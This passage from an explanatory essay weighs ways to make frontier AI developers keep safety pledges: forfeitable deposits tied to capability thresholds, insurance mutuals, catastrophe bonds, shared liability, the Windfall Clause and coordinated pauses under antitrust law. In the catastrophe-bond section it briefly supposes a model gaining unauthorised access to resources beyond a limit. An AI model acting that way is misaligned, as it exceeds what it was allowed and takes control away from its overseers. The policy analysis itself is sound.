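A developer should forfeit its deposit only if it fails to respond when a model crosses a threshold. If it finds that a model has crossed the threshold and builds the promised filters, it keeps the deposit, so testing honestly costs it no more than building the filters.

If the filters and the delay cost $200 million, weak elicitation still saves the developer $80 million on average, because it makes the developer 40 percentage points less likely to find a crossing. This incentive exists under today's pledges too, without any deposit. An outside laboratory can correct the problem by repeating the trial. If the developer would forfeit $1.5 billion for deliberately weak testing, the expected penalty would exceed the $200 million it saves by hiding a crossing when the chance of being caught is more than about 13%.

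But nobody should lose $1.5 billion for an honest mistake, so the contract has to specify the testing procedure, including the tools, the number of attempts and the outsider's access. The imaginary developer could add this to its pledge:

> We will place $1.5 billion with an independent trustee for three years. We will forfeit it if we release a model without the promised filters after our trial or the outside laboratory's shows that the model has crossed the threshold. We will also forfeit it if we depart from the agreed testing procedure or deny the laboratory access. We will not forfeit any of it merely because a trial shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

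The money should go to someone who can't influence the finding. If the laboratory received the money, it would have a reason to find breaches, and a rival developer that received it would have a reason to allege them. A fund for public safety research might be suitable, as long as the laboratory couldn't apply to it.

### Whether money would help

The best reason for caution about putting money at stake is that test results can fall close to the threshold. If $1.5 billion depended on a result as close as METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, both sides would hire experts and lawyers to argue over it. A developer that had kept its pledge but faced a 5% chance of an adverse ruling would lose $75 million on average. Developers might reasonably refuse to sign, or sign only pledges too narrow to break.

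Money also can't make up for the worst harms. A mine bond works because the regulator can use it to restore the land, and OSMRE may draw on other funds if the bond is too small. But no fund could restore thousands of lives. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that few people, if any, would be left to hold responsible after an existential catastrophe. A forfeit for missing safeguards partly avoids this problem, because the developer pays before any harm occurs.

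A company may also treat the payment as a fee for breaking its pledge. If breaking the pledge would gain the company $2 billion and is certain to cost it $1.5 billion, the board could decide to pay and regard the matter as closed. Without a set payment, it would have to admit to breaking a promise. IPE reports that after Enel missed its target, one investor similarly worried that such payments could weaken companies' motivation to meet their targets. The worry is plausible, but neither the Enel case nor the smoking trial measured whether the payment changed anyone's sense of obligation.

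Reputation, however, has been a weak constraint on the most demanding promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before it had to keep it, and drew some criticism but forfeited no money. If it had backed the pledge with a three-year deposit, it would have had to wait out the term, forfeit the deposit, or persuade a trustee that the change was justified. But it might never have made the pledge on those terms.

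Money paid in advance also addresses a problem that reputation and lawsuits can't. A company with $50 billion in assets loses at most $50 billion, whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the distortions that insurance could correct, along with competition for market share and overconfident founders. An insurer that charges more for riskier conduct makes the company pay some of the cost before any damage occurs.

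Money seems best suited to promises that an outsider can check without much judgement, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. It would be much harder to use for a promise to keep risk "acceptable", because a large sum would depend on how that word was interpreted.

### Insurance and bonds for AI disasters

Most detailed proposals for AI put a price on risk instead of requiring a deposit, and insurance is the most developed. LawAI, a legal research institute, says insurers might press their clients to be safer because lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract customers, and because an insurer that has sold a policy keeps whatever it saves on claims. But Trout also cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. A premium based on a developer's own test results would reward weak elicitation, as a badly designed forfeit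 would.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that frontier developers could form a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that they own together. Each member would help pay for a disaster caused by another, so it would have a reason to insist that the others have good safeguards. American nuclear operators already have a mutual. The United States also divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers: ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes after that.

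For AI, the government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of dangerous capabilities. Premiums would then depend less on what developers choose to look for. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which presumably stands to gain if such insurance spreads, but the report openly discusses the obstacles. It recommends that insurers exclude some risks for now, including losses that spread from a failure at a major model provider.

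Developers are unlikely to form such a mutual unprompted. In his 2025 article, Trout therefore favours a law that would require insurance only for catastrophic risks and would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the law by paying premiums to itself. He had earlier proposed that the government insure developers and charge them fees based on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers' own. The survey's scoring method is meant to reward honest answers. Developers would pay the fees before any disaster, and the money could help fund safety research.

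A catastrophe bond would bring in other investors, who put money into a separate fund and receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue such bonds and pay more interest if an independent index rates their safety practices poorly. As with a credit rating, a developer could lower its interest payments by improving its safeguards.

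The bonds would cover little of the damage from a major disaster. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want to be paid that 2% plus four to six times as much again, or 10% to 14% a year in total. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Trout and colleagues discuss a disaster with $100 billion in direct damage, of which the bonds would pay for at most half a percent. The bonds would also give developers little financial incentive to be safe, since even if the whole gap between 10% and 14% reflected safety practices, a developer with $100 million of cover would save only $4 million a year.

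The bonds also need a trigger. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to resources above some limit, would be quick, but nobody knows which events reliably indicate a catastrophe. The article suggests moving the money into escrow after a measurable failure and paying it out once a court has confirmed who is liable.

The article argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the product. Trout and colleagues argue that developers know far more about the risk than buyers do, so somebody would still have to do the costly work of assessing it.

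An article in Lawfare proposes shared residual liability. If one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. As with a mutual insurer, this would give them a reason to watch one another, although a careful developer could have to pay for damage caused by a reckless one that it had no power to stop.

A developer that signed the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. The trigger is financial success rather than a dangerous capability, so a developer could honour the clause in full while ignoring every threshold in its safety framework. The clause could still spread the benefits of AI more widely and might slightly reduce the reward for winning a race.

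### Promises that wait for rivals

An assurance contract would address the problem behind competitor clauses, which is that no developer wants to stop alone. Anthropic has made a statement that comes close to offering one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. But "expect" is weaker than a promise, and the statement lists no required signatories, sets no date and commits no money.

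Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. When one developer's model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, that developer pauses work on it and the others pause related work. They resume once they have added precautions and met agreed safety thresholds. In the mildest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In stronger versions, the developers agree in advance to pause, or each signs a contract with the same auditor.

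The stronger versions may be illegal in the United States. Felstead explains that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. The Supreme Court has already rejected a safety defence from engineers who argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Notifying rivals, verifying compliance and punishing defectors would make a pause work but would also help prove that the companies had an agreement, and a shared escrow fund would be especially clear evidence of one.

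A law requiring the pause would remove most of this problem. So would a deposit that one developer made without any understanding with its rivals, since the antitrust rule applies to agreements. But a developer that makes a deposit alone gets no assurance from it that others will stop too.

Employees could try the same idea without their companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal, contains a draft pledge under which researchers would stop work on making models more capable for at least K months if at least N people at every frontier developer signed, with both numbers still undecided. One reader replied that less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would also need staff from xAI. Signatories would risk their salaries but would not forfeit a deposit if they backed out.

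Some employees of AI companies want coordination of this kind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. By signing, they asked governments to act but did not commit to stop work themselves.

No leading developer appears to have adopted any of these schemes for its capability thresholds. The frameworks described earlier contain no deposit, bond or automatic payment, and in July 2026 Trout and colleagues still described the mutual and the catastrophe bonds as things the industry would have to build. Contributors to their report included people from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Trout and colleagues state that this doesn't commit either company to the report's ideas.
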